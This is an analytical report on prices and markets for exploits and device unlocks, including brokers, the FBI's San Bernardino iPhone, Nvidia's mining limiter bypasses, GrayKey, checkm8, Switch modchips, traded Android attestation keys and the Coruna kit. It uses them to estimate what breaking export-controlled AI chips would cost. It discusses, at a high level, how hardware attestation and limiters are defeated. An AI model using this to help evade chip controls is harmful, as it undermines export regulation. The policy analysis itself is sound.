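A buyer should pay less for an exploit that lasts three months than for one that lasts two years, so faster fixes should put some downward pressure on prices. Prices rose anyway, which is some evidence that exploits became more expensive to find. But faster fixes could also have raised prices, because agencies that lose their exploits sooner have to buy more of them.

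In September 2023, Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for exploits. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* interpreted this as a hundredfold increase from $200,000. The firm's own announcement gave a range from $200,000 to $20 million, so a payment of $200,000 would still have fit the offer. Paganini (2023), in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*, quoted the firm as saying that demand was high and that the end user was a country outside NATO. That condition and the sanctions on Russia put off many Western researchers. If they refuse the money, the lack of sellers is not evidence of what the exploit costs to find, and a Russian buyer may have to pay more than others for the same exploit.

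Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, told TechCrunch that the prices might be temporary and depended heavily on what was available, according to Cyber Security News. CPO Magazine suggested, as the simplest theory, that the firm had no intention of paying anywhere near $20 million. In the one case that reached an American court, it paid much less, about $1.3 million in total for eight exploits that a manager had stolen from his employer, a US defence contractor. A thief can sell for less because he doesn't have to pay to find the exploits.

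Publishing a price costs nothing, so an untested firm's price list doesn't establish a minimum for what a break sells for or costs to find. In the month it was founded, Advanced Security Solutions, another Emirati firm, offered $20 million for a way to take over any smartphone by text message, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025). In July 2026, Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* reported that convicted felons ran IRIS C2, an American startup that advertised possible million-dollar payouts, and that their earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies.

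### What buyers have paid

Records of completed sales are rarer, and the amounts are smaller. The largest set comes from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files and emails, and the security researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich searched them for exploit purchases. Hacking Team had bought non-exclusive rights to three exploits for Adobe's Flash player from a Russian researcher, Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. It paid $80,500 for exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000, and $95,000 for a Windows exploit whose seller had first asked $150,000.

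Those discounts, of a fifth and of more than a third, show that any asking price may be well above the sale price. The Flash sales also show that one customer's price can reveal little about the cost of finding an exploit. If Toropov sold the first exploit to three other customers at the same price, he earned $180,000 from it, and his search could have cost four times what Hacking Team paid. The emails don't show how many others bought it. For the first sale, he received half the money at once and the rest over the next two months.

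Most of these were exploits for single desktop programs. Breaking into a modern phone takes a chain of several exploits, all of which must work. If a team has even a 50 per cent chance of finding each of four, its chance of finding all four is about 6 per cent. That alone could explain much of the gap between Hacking Team's prices, in the tens of thousands, and Crowdfense's, in the millions.

In a 2007 paper, former NSA employee Charlie Miller described selling a Linux exploit. One American agency offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so readily that he suspected he had asked too little, but that price depended on the exploit working with a particular version of Linux, and he finally accepted $50,000 without the condition. The offers varied widely, though the cost of finding the exploit was the same. Brokers reduce this uncertainty about price for a fee. One known as the Grugq told Forbes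 in 2012 that he had arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000 and kept 15 per cent.

Chinese prices would be the most useful ones for judging governed chips, but they are scarce. At the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, a researcher from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 won $200,000 in 2018 for an iPhone exploit chain. Zerodium was then advertising $1.5 million for a similar exploit. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese intelligence had used the winning chain against Uyghurs before Apple fixed it. Rival buyers had not bid up the prize, because the researcher already had a salary and Beijing had just stopped its experts from entering foreign contests.

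Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a contractor to the Chinese police and security ministry, listed a fee of about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. The fee was for the results of a break-in, so it is almost no guide to what the method cost to develop.

### What criminals pay

The cheapest exploits are those for publicly known flaws. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) recorded exploit sales from July 2010 to April 2017 on a Russian-language criminal forum he called RuMarket. After excluding sellers whom the forum had banned or reported as swindlers, he had 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software, sold in 38 packages. Prices ranged from $150 to $8,000, and the median for a stand-alone exploit was about $2,000.

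RuMarket's sellers dealt mainly in flaws that the makers had already announced, so somebody else had paid to find them. Half of the stand-alone exploits appeared on the forum within 75 days of the flaw's announcement. Buyers paid for code that worked on machines whose owners had not installed the fix. When one seller asked $3,000 for an exploit that others could identify, an administrator stopped the sale because it was "public (if not today, tomorrow)".

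Java exploits lost about 1.4 per cent of their price for each 1 per cent increase in age, while exploits for Microsoft and Adobe products kept almost all their value. The Java estimate is based on only five exploits, so the exact rate means little. Allodi connects the lasting value of the Microsoft and Adobe exploits with ordinary users' slowness to update. An exploit for a flaw in silicon, which no update can remove, might hold its price even better, as long as buyers could not get it free.

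Criminals could also rent exploit kits, which are servers that attack visitors' computers with a choice of exploits. The median rental price was $400 for a few weeks, and prices fell over the period. Allodi found that more expensive packages were less likely to appear in large-scale attacks. When a package's price was about 2.7 times as high, its odds of appearing were nearly two-thirds lower. His sample was small, and the correlation does not prove that price was the cause, but it fits the commonsense view that a break spreads furthest after its price has dropped to what ordinary criminals can afford.

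### The San Bernardino iPhone

One break has both a well-documented price and a later estimate of what it could have cost. On 2 December 2015, a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone 5c, but it had a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection, but Apple refused. The day before the hearing in March, the government said an outside party had shown it another way in, and a week later the government had the data.

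James Comey, the FBI's director, hinted that the bureau had paid more to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone than he would earn in his remaining seven years and four months in the job, which reporters calculated as at least $1.3 million. Senator Dianne Feinstein put the price at $900,000 during a 2017 hearing. The Washington Post gave the same figure in 2021, when it identified the seller as Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm, and reported that one of its founders had found the first flaw in the exploit chain before the attack. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details of the method, so in effect it had paid for an unlocking service.

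In March 2016, outside engineers were instead proposing to copy the phone's memory and restore the copy after every few guesses, which would reset the count of failed attempts. Comey said publicly that this did not work. That September Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge University, showed that it did. The BBC reported that he had spent four months on the work and about $100 on parts. His equipment could try every four-digit passcode in less than two days.

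If four months of an expert's time costs $40,000, the $900,000 the FBI paid was more than twenty times the cost of Skorobogatov's project. The comparison is a little unfair to Azimuth, because Skorobogatov could have failed. But even if he had only a one-in-five chance of success, the expected cost would have been $40,000 ÷ 0.2, or $200,000, which is less than a quarter of what the FBI paid. Schechter's measure is the lowest expected cost for anyone, so the FBI's price was a valid upper bound on it but a poor estimate.

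The FBI paid part of the difference for speed. A four-month project that began on the day of the court order would have finished in June, and the FBI had told a judge that it needed the data. It also had only one phone with the evidence on it, whereas Skorobogatov could ruin a few while he practised. The low price of his parts understates what his method required, because removing a phone's memory chip and working out how it communicates takes rare skill. Azimuth had that kind of skill and a head start, and very few other firms could have offered the FBI the same thing that month.

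The methods also differed in cost per phone. Azimuth's tool could presumably have opened another iPhone 5c with the same software for very little, though Comey said it worked on only "a narrow slice of phones". Skorobogatov's method requires taking each phone apart and spending up to two days guessing its passcode. It was cheaper to find, so it would have been the better choice for a police force with one phone, had it been ready. Someone with ten thousand phones might have preferred to pay $900,000 for Azimuth's tool.

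### From phones to chips

No broker appears to publish a price for breaking an AI chip. The well-known lists cover phones, browsers, messaging apps and other common software. But chip breaks do have a market value. Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police, sued a former contractor in July 2026 over a flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips that Magnet had been using for its customers. A competitor had published the flaw the month before, and Magnet told the court that this had reduced the flaw's value (Сизов, 2026, *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів*). This source, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, gives no price for the flaw.

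Magnet complained that Apple could now fix the flaw, but the headline of Chawake (2026), *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline*, implies that Apple cannot, at least in phones already sold. If so, much of the lost value must come from competition, because a police force is unlikely to pay as much for a method that anybody can download. The closest thing to a price for breaking a governed chip is the $1 million that a group of thieves asked in 2022 for a way around Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its gaming cards.

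Phone exploit prices probably overstate the cost of breaking a chip in one respect. Brokers pay most for exploits that work remotely on someone else's phone, without the victim touching anything. The owner of a governed chip doesn't need such an exploit, because he can open the case, attach instruments and try again after each failure, and nobody will notice until the chip next has to answer a check. But extracting an attestation key from the silicon may require a well-equipped laboratory, while phone thieves and spies can often use software alone. Phone exploit prices therefore don't show what extracting a key would cost.

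A chip break could still be worth as much to a buyer as a phone exploit. Suppose a break adds $5,000 to the profit on each smuggled chip, shipments average 1,000 chips, and each shipment has a one-in-five chance of exposing the method. Schechter and Smith's formula divides the gain per shipment, $5 million, by the chance of exposure, which values the break at $25 million. If applying the break costs $4,000 a chip, the gain per shipment drops to $1 million and the value to $5 million. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how strongly the cost of applying a break affects what a smuggler would pay for it.

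A large buyer could afford an AI chip exploit even if it cost as much as one for a phone. Crowdfense offered $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024, which would buy between 140 and 195 smuggled chips at the $36,000 to $50,000 each implied by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's figures. A single large shipment is worth many times that. A network that moves a few dozen chips at a time couldn't afford the exploit, and would have to wait for the price to fall or pay someone else to unlock the chips.

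A state with its own laboratory would pay for staff and equipment instead of buying a break from a broker, and it would have no reason to sell a break it found. That break would never get a market price, so the lack of a price for breaks of governed chips is no evidence that nobody has broken them.

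## Unlocking phones, consoles and graphics cards

Brokers mostly buy exploits for use against other people's devices. Another trade serves people who want to break the security of a device they already hold, such as a gamer who wants free games or a detective with a suspect's phone. The owner of a governed chip would be in much the same position.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent for a governed AI chip is a restriction that Nvidia put on its own gaming cards. Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people called miners to do huge amounts of a repetitive calculation called hashing on their computers. Gaming cards were good at this, and miners bought so many that gamers could hardly find one. On 18 February 2021, Nvidia said its next card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and do it at about half speed. It also announced a separate line of cards for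 miners (Wuebbling 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

The limiter was partly in the driver, the software through which a computer uses its graphics card. Bryan Del Rizzo, Nvidia's head of communications, said the limiter was "not just a driver thing", because a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it.

The card went on sale on 25 February, and within three weeks Nvidia had accidentally defeated its own limiter. It gave developers and Windows testers a trial driver, number 470.05, that lacked the complete throttling code, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The RTX 3060 had been mining at 25 million hashes a second (MH/s). Notebookcheck reported that it reached 45 to 50 with the trial driver, which is nearly its full speed. Nvidia admitted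 the mistake on 16 March and withdrew the driver, but copies were already easy to find elsewhere. Some owners apparently also had to alter the card's firmware, though Tom's Hardware's testers did not, according to *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

Nobody had to look for this break. The handshake may have been sound, but Nvidia could issue a driver that skipped it. Any maker that can lift a restriction for its own engineers has the same weakness, however good the chip is.

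Nvidia reinstated the limiter on the RTX 3060 with another driver. On 18 May it extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR), as Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards already sold kept their full speed.

Outsiders took longer to make progress. On 15 August 2021, less than three months after the first relabelled cards shipped, a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised LHR cards from 50 per cent to between 68 and 70 per cent of their full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). The update worked with Nvidia's latest drivers on Windows and Linux. Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* estimated that an RTX 3060 Ti could now reach 41 MH/s, compared with about 60 without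 the limiter.

Some miners got round Nvidia's mining limiter without breaking it. The program T-Rex used the idle 30 per cent of a card to mine a second cryptocurrency. HotHardware's *NiceHash Unlocks 100% Of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 30 LHR Mining Limiter* reports that a seller in China built desktop cards from the laptop version of the RTX 3060, which had no limiter. A smuggler could do something similar if the rules for governed chips left out one useful model.

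Demand for a full bypass soon attracted fraud. In February 2022 someone calling himself Sergey advertised a tool to restore full speed, but its installer infected the buyer's computer with malware, PC Gamer's *That tool that was supposed to unlock the full hash rate* reported. People who want a break for an illicit purpose can seldom check it before buying or complain afterwards, which should make them pay less for one from a stranger.

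### The million-dollar bypass

Later that month a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and took, by its own count, more than a terabyte of files. The group used the stolen source code to build a driver without the limiter and offered it for $10, then raised the price to $1 million, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*. The higher price was public by 2 March. An individual miner might buy a copy for $10, but $1 million makes sense only for a buyer who would use the bypass on thousands of cards or resell it. Lapsus$ had such buyers in mind, saying that a bypass that left the card's firmware alone meant "big money for any miner developer", according to Digital Trends' *Hackers try to cash in on crypto mining tool for Nvidia GPUs*.

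Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* called the price shortsighted, because free programs already restored some of the lost speed and Ethereum planned to stop using graphics cards that year. A rough calculation supports this. The full bypass that appeared in May added about 30 MH/s to an RTX 3080 Ti, somewhat more than a quarter of its top speed. Such a card then earned about $3.50 a day, so the extra speed was worth about $1 a day. Ethereum mining ended on 15 September, 197 days after 2 March, so a buyer would have needed around 5,000 of these expensive cards running constantly to recover $1 million. Mining paid better in March than in May, so the true number was probably lower, but the buyer also had to trust thieves who had shown no proof that the tool worked.

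No sale is publicly known. Lapsus$ did publish other files, including source code for Nvidia's data-centre and AI drivers, according to SemiAnalysis. A theft from the maker can therefore make it easier to find breaks in products that did not interest the thieves.

### NiceHash's bypass and its secret

On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program restored LHR cards to 100 per cent of their mining speed, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported. This came almost 15 months after the launch of the RTX 3060 and about a year after the limiter's wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reported tests in which an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 77 MH/s to about 109, and only the heat of its memory kept the testers from pushing it further. The program ran only on Windows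 and only for Ethereum's kind of hashing. It did not unlock the RTX 3050 or the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which Nvidia had released that year with a third version of the limiter. The 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 stayed at about 65 MH/s.

NiceHash did not say how the bypass worked. Its FAQ attributed it to "Kind of Magic" and linked to the Queen song. HotHardware thought the company wanted to keep Nvidia from fixing the flaw, and Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumed the same. KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs* thought NiceHash was more likely guarding the method from rival developers, who would copy it into their own programs. Either motive would make commercial sense, and NiceHash may well have had both.

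NiceHash gained very little from its secrecy, because another mining company, Kryptex (2022), offered its customers a 100 per cent unlock through NBMiner the next day. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* describes the timing as suspicious and raises the possibility that the teams were talking to each other or that Nvidia had helped them. But according to a support page by Awesome Miner, which makes software for managing mining machines, three programs had the unlock and it works only with Nvidia drivers 512.15 to 512.77. If every program depended on the same few drivers, Nvidia had probably introduced one mistake that several teams then noticed.

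Nvidia restored the limiter within 18 days. Its driver 512.95 cut LHR cards back to between 50 and 70 per cent of full speed, and an RTX 3060 fell from 46 MH/s to 25. But Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*, pointed out that miners could avoid the limit by keeping the old driver. On 25 May Kryptex told its customers to do so. Gamers usually want the newest driver because it supports new games, but miners didn't have that reason to update.

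Owners could find it harder to keep a governed chip on old software. The mining limiter worked entirely inside the owner's computer, whereas a location check involves a distant server. Attestations can include a chip's software version, so the server could reject any chip running an old version. The owner would then need a break that also faked the version.

NiceHash soon released a version that unlocked the two remaining cards to 90 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. A reader commented below the article that NBMiner had done the same more than a week earlier.

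| Date | Event | Share of full Ethereum speed | Cards affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the limiter | About 50% | RTX 3060 |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's own driver omits it | 90–100% | RTX 3060 |
| August 2021 | NBMiner's partial bypass | 68–70% | LHR cards then on sale |
| March 2022 | Lapsus$ asks $1 million | 100% claimed, never shown | LHR cards |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash's bypass | 100% | All but the RTX 3050 and 12 GB RTX 3080 |
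| Late May 2022 | Nvidia's new driver | 50–70% | Only cards whose owners updated |
| Mid-2022 | NBMiner and NiceHash | 90% | RTX 3050 and 12 GB RTX 3080 |
| October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limiter | 100% | All |

Ethereum stopped using graphics cards a month before Nvidia removed the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* said the limiter had already been practically pointless for some time.

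The limiter denied miners full speed on most of the affected cards for a year, and the complete bypass was useful for only four months. It is less clear whether the limiter achieved its purpose. Early in 2022 HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool* compared Nvidia's quarterly sales of mining processors, $24 million, with its gaming revenue of $3.42 billion. Sales of mining processors would probably have been higher if the limiter had driven many miners to buy them. A card at 70 per cent of its speed could still make money, so miners did not need to wait for a complete break. A smuggler would not need to wait for one either if a partial break left him enough profit.

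Nvidia later used a limiter for export control as well. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, had the same basic specifications as the RTX 5090 but 29 per cent less AI performance on paper. A user of the Chinese forum Chiphell reported that the card locked itself three seconds after it detected certain kinds of AI work or mining, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* warned that a properly signed driver without the restriction might leak from Nvidia, as in 2021, and that this time a state with spies would be among those trying to get around the limiter. That seems right, because an intelligence service could try to recruit somebody who had the driver, while miners had to wait for Nvidia to make a mistake.

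### Phones: free, by the unit and by subscription

Commercial phone-unlocking firms sell the use of a break without handing over the break itself. In early 2018 the American firm Grayshift offered police forces a small box called GrayKey. *A Former Apple Security Engineer's Company Will Unlock Your iPhone X* (Reisinger, 2018) reported that marketing material obtained by Forbes quoted $15,000 for 300 uses or $30,000 for unlimited use. The cheaper version works out at $50 a phone. Route Fifty's *Unlocking iPhones at $50 a pop* (2018) compared that with the $900,000 that the FBI reportedly paid to open the San Bernardino phone two years earlier.

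The comparison exaggerates the change because Grayshift expected to sell to hundreds of police forces. Like any exploit seller with many customers, it could charge each one a small part of the cost of finding the exploit.

Grayshift tried to stop customers from passing the service around. Malwarebytes' *For $15,000, GrayKey promises to crack iPhone passcodes for police* (2018) reports that the $15,000 box needed an internet connection, through which the firm counted the uses, and worked only on the network where the customer had set it up. Grayshift therefore protected its break with the same kind of control that a governed chip would have, in which the device reports to its maker and does not work elsewhere.

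Prices later rose. Vice reported that Grayshift raised the annual subscription to $18,000 in 2019 and told a police department that getting into iPhones was becoming harder and required more research. Documents from another police department, described by iMore, show a later licence with only 30 unlocks for phones whose passcode the police lacked. Extra unlocks started at $3,845 for five, or $769 each. Apple's improvements must explain some of the rise, but police forces had also come to depend on the product and had few other suppliers.

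| Way of paying | Price | Cost per phone |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's single purchase, 2016 | About $900,000 | About $900,000 |
| GrayKey, limited, 2018 | $15,000 a year for 300 uses | $50 if the customer uses all 300 |
| GrayKey, unlimited, 2018 | $30,000 | $30 for 1,000 phones |
| GrayKey, limited, 2019 | $18,000 a year for 300 uses | $60 if the customer uses all 300 |
| GrayKey, later extra pack | $3,845 for five uses | $769 |
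| checkm8, 2019 | Free | The user's time |

The free entry in the table is checkm8, an exploit that a researcher known as axi0mX published in September 2019. It attacks the first code that an iPhone runs when it starts. Apple writes this code into the chip at the factory and cannot change it afterwards, so checkm8 works for as long as the phone does. It covered 11 generations, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, and hundreds of millions of phones still in use, according to an interview with its developer that Zeus News reproduced. The previous public exploit of this kind was for the iPhone 4 in 2010, according to Digital Trends.

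By his own account, axi0mX found the flaw by studying a fix that Apple had made in 2018 to similar code elsewhere in the phone. Apple could update that code because it was in software, but it could not update the flawed copy in the silicon. A software fix may therefore unintentionally reveal a similar flaw in hardware that the maker cannot correct.

Checkm8 required the user to connect the phone to a computer and repeat the procedure after every restart. It also did not defeat the Secure Enclave, the separate part of the chip that guards the passcode and encryption keys. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, who described the flaw for the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for security weaknesses, gave it a base score of only 5.6 out of 10. Such scores are lower when an attack requires physical access to the device. That reduction is misplaced for governed chips, because the most likely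 attacker owns the chip.

The unlocking firms stayed in business after checkm8 was released. Volunteers built a free jailbreak on it within about six weeks, and companies that sell tools to police added the exploit to their products over the next few months. Police forces could have used the free code, but they were willing to pay for tools that worked reliably, came with support and produced evidence fit for a court.

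The checkm8 exploit failed on the A12 and A13 chips in newer iPhones. Its developer said it relied on several flaws together, some of them minor, and that Apple had corrected a few in the newer designs, according to iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained*. The lawsuit by Magnet Forensics, which now sells GrayKey, involves the same two chips. The flaw in them became public only in June 2026, so the public had no comparable method for almost seven years after checkm8. Police forces with a contract could buy access for at least some of that time.

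### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo's Switch, launched in March 2017, contains an Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1. Like an iPhone, the console starts from code that its maker cannot alter after manufacture, and a flaw in this code gave anyone holding the console complete control of it. At least three groups found the flaw within about a year. Katherine Temkin of ReSwitched, a team of volunteers, reported it to Nvidia and planned to publish it in June 2018. The group fail0verflow, known for breaking earlier consoles, had set itself a 90-day delay before publishing, which ended on 25 April. Team Xecuter meant to make money from the flaw.

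Somebody published the flaw anonymously on 23 April, and both of the other groups released their own work within about a day. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by then. Temkin had worried that a paid product would appear before ordinary owners knew their consoles were vulnerable. Nintendo and Nvidia could not fix consoles already sold, but new ones had corrected chips from mid-2018.

Team Xecuter began selling its product in June 2018 for about $50. Buyers got a small plug that started the break and a licence for software that then ran on the console. Free software from the volunteers did much of the same, but Team Xecuter's also made it easy to load pirated games, which is presumably what most buyers wanted. Like Grayshift, the group tried to stop others from copying the break it sold. It tied each licence to one console and included code that could lock the console of anybody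 who tampered with the software.

In 2020 Team Xecuter released a small circuit board that the buyer or a repair shop had to solder into the newer consoles. The corrected chip in these consoles had not stopped the trade, but exploiting them now took an hour or so of delicate work instead of just plugging something in.

That October American prosecutors charged three of the group's leaders, Gary Bowser (a Canadian), Max Louarn (a Frenchman) and Yuanning Chen (who was in China). They said the business had brought in at least tens of millions of dollars. Bowser pleaded guilty, agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million and in February 2022 was sentenced to 40 months in prison. The prosecution ended the Team Xecuter brand, but other makers, many of them in China, copied the board, and hobbyists later designed a version around a general-purpose chip that costs a few dollars. A similar prosecution would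 be unlikely if the seller worked for, or was protected by, a state that wanted governed chips unlocked.

### Keys that make one phone pass for another

Android phones contain attestation keys similar to those in AI chips. A banking app can check whether the phone it runs on is genuine and unmodified. The phone signs its response with a key that its maker installed in protected hardware, and a certificate that traces back to Google authenticates the key. Phones whose owners have replaced the software fail this check, and some of those owners want to pass it so they can use their banking apps again. Fraud operators who run large numbers of altered phones also want to pass it.

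Owners of unlocked phones can get keys that other people trade. The keys come from cheap or badly protected devices, or leak from manufacturers, and anyone who loads one into suitable software can make another phone's answers look genuine. Enthusiasts post keys free on forums and messaging channels, while sellers offer keys that they promise to share with only a few people. A key from a poorly protected phone model can be used by owners of much better protected ones.

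Google responds by revoking keys. It publishes a list of certificates it no longer trusts, and a phone using a listed key fails the strict form of the check. A key posted publicly does not last long, because Google can download it too, but one that a seller gives to a dozen customers may work for much longer. Holders of these keys therefore face the choice that Axelrod and Iliev described, between using a key heavily now and keeping it working for longer.

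Revoking a stolen key was difficult because many phones shared it. Android's rules let makers put the same key in batches of at least 100,000 phones, so that apps could not use a unique permanent key to track a phone's owner. A thief who extracted the shared key could pass as any phone in the batch, and Google could not revoke it without also rejecting the honest owners' phones. Newer phones instead get short-lived certificates from Google over the internet. A stolen certificate soon expires, and Google can refuse to issue a replacement.

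AI chips in a data centre don't need such anonymity, at least from their maker, so each can have its own permanent key. If people shared copies of that key, the checker would soon notice, because the same chip would seem to answer from two places at once. The Android trade mainly shows the risk from the weakest model in a range. If the checker accepts an old chip's key as readily as a new one's, and does not compare the reported model with the customer's records, people will attack the old chip.

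### Unpaid work and small stakes

None of these markets provides a reliable estimate of identification cost, and the free breaks are the worst guide. Suppose four volunteers spent 15 hours a week for ten months breaking a console. Their unpaid work would total about 2,600 hours, worth $390,000 at $150 an hour, or about two cents for each of the 18 million consoles that Nintendo had sold. A company or government that wanted the same work done would have to pay for it, and for the teams that failed.

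Amateurs are also less likely to work on AI chips. A Switch cost $300, so a student who ruined one or two could buy another. A data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. Anybody can rent one by the hour, but no cloud company lets customers open the case. Most people who take these chips apart will work for companies, universities or governments, and only some of them will want to publish. A free break like the one that ended the secrecy around the Switch is therefore less likely for a governed chip, or at least likely to come later.

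However, a working break for a smuggled AI chip could be worth thousands of dollars per chip, and that money would pay for a laboratory, which miners didn't need. A full bypass of the mining limiter was worth about $1 a day per card, and an unlocked Switch saves its owner the price of some games. Nvidia also had less reason to defend the limiter than it would have if a break threatened its export licences, because it sold every limited card it could make whether or not the buyer was a miner.

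Famous breaks also make protections in general look weaker than they are, because a device that nobody breaks gets little attention. Microsoft's Xbox One, on sale from 2013, went about ten years without a public break that was much use to pirates, partly because it was well designed. Microsoft's engineers also credited a decision to let any owner run home-made programs for a small fee, which left hobbyists with little to gain from breaking the console. A location check that never slows the chip would have a similar advantage, because honest owners would have no reason to help anyone defeat it.

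## Resale, theft and capture of state-grade exploits

Phone-unlocking firms guard their breaks because they would have nothing to sell without them. Intelligence agencies and their contractors have at least as much reason to be careful and more money to spend on vetting and sealed networks, so they should be at least as able as anyone to keep a break secret. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from attacks on iPhones, because security companies sometimes recover an exploit from one attacker's website and recognise it months later on another's.

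### Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes what the company knows about how one iPhone exploit kit spread. In February 2025 Google's researchers caught part of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using. (Surveillance companies sell governments finished spying systems with the exploits included.) That summer the researchers found the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group delivered it only to selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever it was. The criminals once used a debugging version by mistake, and Google learned from the comments and code names left in it that the developers probably called the kit Coruna.

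Coruna contained 23 exploits, which formed five complete chains. Each chain had to defeat several of the iPhone's defences in turn, some of which depend on features of Apple's chips.

| Defence | What an attacker gains by defeating it | Exploits in Coruna |
|---|---|---|
| Browser engine | Control of the browser's memory | 5 |
| Pointer authentication, a check that Apple's chips make on addresses in memory | The ability to run code of the attacker's choice | 5 |
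| Sandbox | A way out of the browser into the rest of the phone | 2 |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | Control of nearly everything | 6 |
| Page Protection Layer | The power to change memory that Apple closes even to the kernel | 5 |

The developers needed 23 exploits because most worked on only a few versions of iOS. Together, the exploits covered versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. Google has found no public catalogue number for 11 of them, so outsiders may never have known about some of the flaws behind them.

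Each user Google saw handled the exploit kit with less stealth, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, than the one before. Google recovered only parts of a chain from the surveillance customer. It collected several browser exploits from the Russian group before somebody shut the server down, and it got the whole kit, in several hundred samples, from the criminals. The criminals' use ended whatever secrecy remained for all the other holders.

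By the time the three groups used the kit, it had lost most of its value. Apple had fixed the flaw behind its newest browser exploit on 22 January 2024, so an iPhone with that update was safe from all three. The surveillance customer was using the kit 13 months after the fix, and the criminals nearly two years after it. Somebody had used the same flaw as a zero-day before the fix, but it is unknown how long they were the only ones who had it.

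Coruna is weaker evidence for rapid spread than it looks. A holder has good reason to keep a zero-day secret, but much less reason once the maker has fixed the flaw and careful targets have updated. The exploit is still worth something to thieves, who can rob people who haven't updated. Google thinks the case points to an active market for "second hand" zero-days. A silicon flaw in a governed chip would not lose value this way. Its holder would have reason to keep it secret for as long as the chips were worth using, and anyone who stole the break would get it at nearly full value.

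### Who wrote it

Two of Coruna's exploits used flaws that had already been used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed in June 2023. Kaspersky had discovered the campaign on its own staff's phones after noticing odd traffic on the office Wi-Fi. One of the flaws let the attackers bypass the Page Protection Layer, Apple's hardware-backed memory protection, through chip features that Apple had not documented and iOS did not use. Kaspersky could not work out how anyone outside Apple had learned of these features. Russia's security service blamed American intelligence and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied. Kaspersky did not blame any country.

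This is the case here closest to a break of a governed chip. A well-funded team found a weakness in the hardware of a mass-market chip without any public documentation, and criminals were using the resulting exploit by late 2025. But Apple had already blocked access to the vulnerable hardware features with a software update in the summer of 2023. A flaw in silicon can sometimes be fixed in software, if the maker's software sits between the attacker and the flaw and the owner installs the update.

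Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that the kit's exploit for these two flaws is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. The company's analysts downloaded the whole kit from links that still worked and compared the code, because the shared flaws alone would not prove much about who wrote Coruna. Kaspersky had already published the details of the flaws, and other researchers had written their own exploits from them.

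Kaspersky's best clue is an unnecessary check in the exploit. The code tests whether the phone runs iOS 17.2 and whether it has one of the processors Apple released in autumn 2023. The exploit could never work on those phones, because Apple had fixed the flaws months earlier in a test version of iOS 16.5. Kaspersky thinks the kit's five kernel exploits share one body of source code. In its account, the developers added the checks for the newer exploits, and the old one gained them when it was recompiled. Two of the other four were written after Kaspersky discovered Triangulation.

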